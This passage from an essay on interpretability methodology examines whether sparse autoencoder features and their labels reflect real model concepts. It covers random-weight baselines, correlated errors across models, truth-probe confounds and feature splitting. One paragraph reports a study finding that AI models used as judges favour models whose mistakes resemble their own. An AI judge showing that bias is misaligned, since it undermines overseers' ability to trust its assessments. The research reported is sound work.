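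Comparing two types of SAE on the same model avoids that problem. On Gemma 3 1B, the token kept its rank for 91% of GemmaScope features and 68% of BatchTopK features. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 71% and 68%. So the choice of SAE can affect whether a model appears to depend on a feature, though it doesn't always.

One reason is redundancy. If three features each add 2 to a token's score, and the token needs a score of 3 to come first, removing any one of them leaves 4. The token needs any two of the three features, so no single one is necessary. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) seems to show this in an aircraft classifier. Removing a chosen feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, though removing random features had almost no effect.

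Removing a group of features together can reveal effects that don't appear when they are removed one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examined features that help a language model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Removing a selected group lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. As a control, the study also removed equally large groups of features that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Such results are evidence that the group contributes to the task, but any one feature in it might still be unnecessary.

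### What a shared effect adds to a label

Li also planned to test whether features that pass have the same name as their match in the other dictionary. Li named a feature after an object category, such as "dog", if at least half of its activation came from patches covered by objects of that kind. More than nine in ten features got no name, so Li couldn't make the planned comparison. In the few pairs where both features had names, the names matched in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. Two features can evidently share a broad name without having the same effect on the model.

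If matching features have the same effect, they are less likely to be accidents of one dictionary. If that effect is also large, later layers respond to what the features add. Both findings support the claim that the features are part of the model, which we assume when we give them labels such as "dog".

A shared effect doesn't help us choose between "dog" and "fur", because a pair of fur features would pass as easily as a pair of dog features. To choose, a researcher has to look at what removing the feature changes. DINOv2 outputs vectors rather than class names, so the researcher would first need to train a classifier on its output. If "dog" is right, removing the feature should lower the classifier's score for dogs, including hairless breeds, and leave the scores for cats mostly unchanged. If "fur" is right, it should change the scores for long-haired cats and hardly affect the score for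 a hairless dog.

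## How can all the tests agree and the label still be wrong?

A wrong label can pass all the tests if something other than the labelled concept makes the results agree. That could be the method of analysis, training data that all the models share, or a second concept that is present in nearly all the same inputs.

### Plausible labels on an untrained network

A network with random weights has no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced each weight matrix in Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each SAE, a large Llama model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features, then used each label to judge whether the feature fires on highlighted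 words in a text.

In the largest model, the labels for the random network scored about as well as those for the trained one. In a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, the labels scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were easier to tell apart in small models.

The examples that Heap and colleagues print help to explain this. Each of these features comes from a network with random weights.

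| The feature fires on | Its strongest examples | Its label, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| "trainers" | tennis trainers, medical task trainers, Asics shoes | people who train others, units of measurement, abbreviations |
| "Stark" | Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions, Tony Stark | people or bodies with authority over something |
| "small" | small dogs, a "small" version of a product | adjectives describing size |

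All three features follow a single token. A random network can have such features because it still gives the same token the same starting vector each time. Suppose the inputs are sparse combinations of directions, x = Dz, where z encodes which directions are present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still find z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

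They then used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had a good label.

In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of SAEs similarly argued that single-token features raise the average score because "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and check. They added that Anthropic had run a random-weights control in 2023 and found many single-token features, along with others that nobody could interpret. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what a model learns in training, and both sides would accept that a high average label score isn't evidence of learned concepts.

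The same thing could happen in a comparison between models. Two random networks that use the same tokens could both have a feature that fires on "trainers". Both features would fire on the same texts and get similar labels, but the label "people who train others" would be wrong for both. In practice, random networks seem to produce matching features less readily than good label scores, since few features had a match in the untrained-network controls by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues.

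A researcher can expose this error in one feature by testing it on the word in another sense and on the concept in other words. If "people who train others" is right, the feature should fire on "coach" but not on "trainers" meaning running shoes. Exposing the error in a whole method requires running that method on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions. Probing and even causal analyses can likewise give plausible explanations of random networks, so the paper recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative.

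### Random parts inside the SAE

A different control keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values. The second trains them but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third fixes the encoder directions at random values, so training can change only the threshold at which each feature fires and what that feature adds to the reconstruction.

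The table gives their results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The probes predict a concept, such as a person's profession, from either the single most useful feature or the five most useful, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering the city's other attributes.

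| SAE | Variance captured | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one whose decoder stayed near random. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual scores aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

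"Match" slightly overstates the result. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across all models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the one-feature probe and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal.

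The baselines are also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature that stays "near random" can still turn a long way towards a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a given concept, but it can fire mostly on that concept without doing so. In the version with a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature fires.

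The random encoder is the strictest control, and its scores probably come partly from selection. The SAE had 73,728 features, and the probe used the best one for each concept. Among that many random detectors, some will correlate with almost any concept. A researcher who searches a dictionary for a "fear" feature selects in the same way, so the fair comparison is with the best "fear" feature in a random dictionary of equal size.

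Some of the gaps in the table are also too small to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard evaluations five times on one SAE for the same layer, changing only the seed. Two single runs of the one-feature probe have to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is only 0.03. For five features the threshold is 0.012, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.80 is probably real. These thresholds are only a guide, because the results from Korznikov and colleagues are averages from other SAEs.

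A score can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin tracked several scores as SAEs trained. Two of them are meant to measure how selectively features can be removed, but when the test removed 500 features at a time, both got worse with training, so someone who trusted them would prefer an untrained SAE.

Matching a random baseline to the real dictionary takes care. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to pair up items from, for example, two knowledge graphs, and compares them with a random dictionary of the same size. Under a rule fixed in advance, the paper would keep the claim in its title only if the SAE did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The two dictionaries had similar average numbers of active features (about 123 and 128), but the random one had a median of only 50, and 11% of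 its features never fired on the sample used to set it up. A gap in matching performance could therefore partly reflect how evenly each dictionary spreads its activity.

### Ten models with the same mistake

Random baselines don't help when a feature is real but the models have all learned the same misleading cue. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) documented such cues in classifiers trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds also show a bird feeder, and a classifier could label a photograph of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird". Classifiers with different architectures made the same mistakes on photographs that contained such cues without the object. *Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in multimodal language models, which became worse at recognising an object when a cue of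 this kind was removed.

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in each of ten ImageNet classifiers that fires on the dataset's photographs of hummingbirds. The features correlate strongly across models, and removing any of them lowers the score for "hummingbird". All of this would also be true if the features tracked the feeders in those photographs. An eleventh ImageNet classifier would hardly help tell which they track, but two small sets of photographs would, one of hummingbirds at flowers and one of feeders without birds.

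We can put a number on how little the extra models add. Suppose n models each give an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten models with ρ = 0.8, this is 10/8.2, or about 1.2.

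| Correlation of errors | Ten models count for | The most that any number of models can count for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With ρ = 0.8, even a thousand models provide less evidence than two independent ones. The formula is for averages of numbers, so it only roughly estimates how much evidence ten yes-or-no results about a label provide.

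Language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and both models choose at random among the three wrong ones, they agree a third of the time. The excess over chance, as a share of the largest possible excess, is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.4. If we use that as ρ, ten models count for about two independent ones. This estimate is crude because it ignores whether the models err on the same questions and assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting.

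Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both the company and the architecture differed. So choosing the best model from each of five companies may give less variety than it seems to.

These figures come from answers to questions, and errors in feature labels could be more or less correlated. The figures apply more directly to the language models that write and score the labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models used as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. If one model labels the feeder feature "hummingbird", a similar model may well accept that label.

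### Truth, or what people usually say?

Even when the data has no flaws, a label can be wrong because two concepts go together in almost everything people write. True statements are more common in ordinary text than false ones, so a direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan" could track either truth or how likely the sentence is to be written. Researchers have found directions that separate true from false statements in this way in many language models. The two labels lead to different predictions for other kinds of sentences.

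| Statement | Is it true? | Do people often write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | rarely |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes |
| Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street | only in the stories | yes |

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction. Directions they found on one topic worked on others, and adding them to the activations made a model treat false statements as true. To test likelihood as a rival explanation, they trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. The probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones when truth and likelihood differed.

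In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used negated sentences to test two earlier methods for detecting what a model believes. Probes that worked on plain statements often failed once the statements contained "not". A probe that classifies "Paris is not in Japan" as false isn't tracking truth, even if it works on plain statements in many models.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They describe the activation for a statement with two directions, g and q:

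activation = constant + τg + τpq

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. If a researcher uses only plain statements, p is always 1, and the direction that separates true from false is g + q. When g and q are at right angles, a statement's score along that direction, apart from the constant, is

τ × (‖g‖² + p‖q‖²)

Suppose g has length 1 and q has length 1.2. A true plain statement scores 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, but a true negated one scores 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so the probe classifies it as false. Adding negated statements to the training set allows a probe to isolate g. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-part structure in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral series. A "truth" direction learned from plain statements could therefore recur in all four models and misclassify negated statements in each.

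*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that not every model has a consistent truth direction. More capable models did better, especially on negation, and probes trained on simple statements also worked on questions and answers. This favours Marks and Tegmark's view for strong models. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that true and false statements became harder to separate when rewording made them less like the models' training data. We would expect this if the direction partly tracks familiarity.

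Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of familiarity directly, using statements that are neither true nor false. Some were about well-known fiction, and others were about invented things that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They trained probes to separate true statements from the rest in 16 open models, then changed how they labelled the "neither" statements and measured how many judgements flipped. Relabelling the unfamiliar statements flipped up to 40% of judgements, whereas relabelling the ones about well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2%. So a probe's boundary between true and not true depends heavily on how it treats unfamiliar statements.

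An obscure fact can't settle whether a direction tracks truth, since a model with no information about the fact can't represent it as true. At best, the direction tracks what the model represents as true. A better test uses popular myths that the model can correct when asked, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. If the direction scores that claim as false, that is evidence against the label "what people usually say". The direction could still track what reliable sources say, which is much harder to separate from truth.

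### A neuron for spots that also carries the species

A feature can also respond to something that occurs alongside its concept, even when it was trained to represent that concept. A concept bottleneck model for birds, for example, first predicts attributes such as spotted wings, then predicts the species from those attributes alone. One researcher fine-tuned such models in two ways on more than 10,000 photographs of 200 species, with one neuron for each of 109 attributes. In sequential training, the attribute neurons learn only from human annotations, and the species classifier is trained afterwards. In joint training, errors in predicting the species also change the attribute neurons.

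Jointly trained models identified about 70% of the species in new photographs, compared with 40% for sequential ones. But when the researcher replaced the neurons' values with the human annotations, accuracy fell to about 15% for the joint models and 30% for the sequential ones. The joint species classifiers evidently relied on something in the neurons besides the attributes, so a neuron labelled "spotted wings" might also encode information about the species.

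One joint model's species classifier worked almost as well on another joint model's attribute neurons as on its own. The neurons therefore matched across training runs in the extra information they carried as well as in the attributes, so comparing runs would not reveal that information. Most of it was in attributes whose annotations hardly vary, which leave the most room for it.

The agreement had limits. All these models started from the same ImageNet-trained network, with new final layers. When the researcher trained whole networks from scratch, the species classifiers no longer worked on each other's neurons, although those networks were also much less accurate. Giving the annotations a very different weight in training had a similar effect. Even when two runs had identical settings, a small classifier could tell at least 82% of the time which run had produced a set of attribute values,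 so the hidden information wasn't in exactly the same form. Retraining only the last layers would be a poor test of the label "spotted wings". A better test would be to compare the neuron with human annotations among birds of one species, which keeps the species constant.

### When a real concept fails the test

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct label because the feature has no counterpart elsewhere. Suppose one SAE has a feature that fires on every mention of fear, and another SAE splits those mentions equally among ten narrower features, such as panic, dread and stage fright. For rare on-off features, the correlation between the broad feature and one that fires on a share s of its tokens is about √s, which here is √0.1, or about 0.32. A search for a single matching feature would find no good match, although the ten features together fire on exactly the same tokens as the broad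 one.

Adding up several features before computing the correlation would reveal this match. Searching over groups also produces more accidental matches, so the researcher should choose the group on one set of texts and test it on another. Splitting does not always explain a failed match, and it explained few of those in Li's tests on image models.

Very large activations can make the most important features fail to recur when the SAE's seed changes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that these features recurred less reliably than others, the reverse of what we would expect. In the models it studied, a few extremely large activations made one direction dominate all the others. Each SAE split that direction among several features, and the split varied with the seed. When the researchers removed the direction before training the SAEs, 73 to 99.5% of the 50 most important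 features recurred across seeds, and the top ten were 1.4 to 2 times as likely to recur as the average feature. Without this correction, a researcher could have dismissed those features as artifacts of a single SAE.

Jedryszek and Crook added a weight penalty during training to make features more reproducible. The penalty hardly changed the average label score, but steering with the features succeeded about twice as often. A feature that fails to recur under one training recipe may therefore recur under another.

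The procedure for detecting a feature can also miss it. Cho and colleagues looked for features that respond to a single whole word, using the tokens that activate each feature most. By this measure, such features were 46 times as common in the GemmaScope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the LlamaScope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where they found almost none. But the LlamaScope SAEs had been converted from one activation rule to another, which changed how their activations were distributed, so the low count didn't show that Llama lacks such features. When Cho and colleagues instead compared each feature's direction with the model's vectors for individual tokens, they found 2,872 candidates in Llama. This method draws only from the most sharply aligned 1% of features in each layer, so finding some candidates isn't surprising. However, every candidate fired on its expected token at least once in 4,096 sequences,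 and removing the feature lowered the model's score for that token in 88% of cases.
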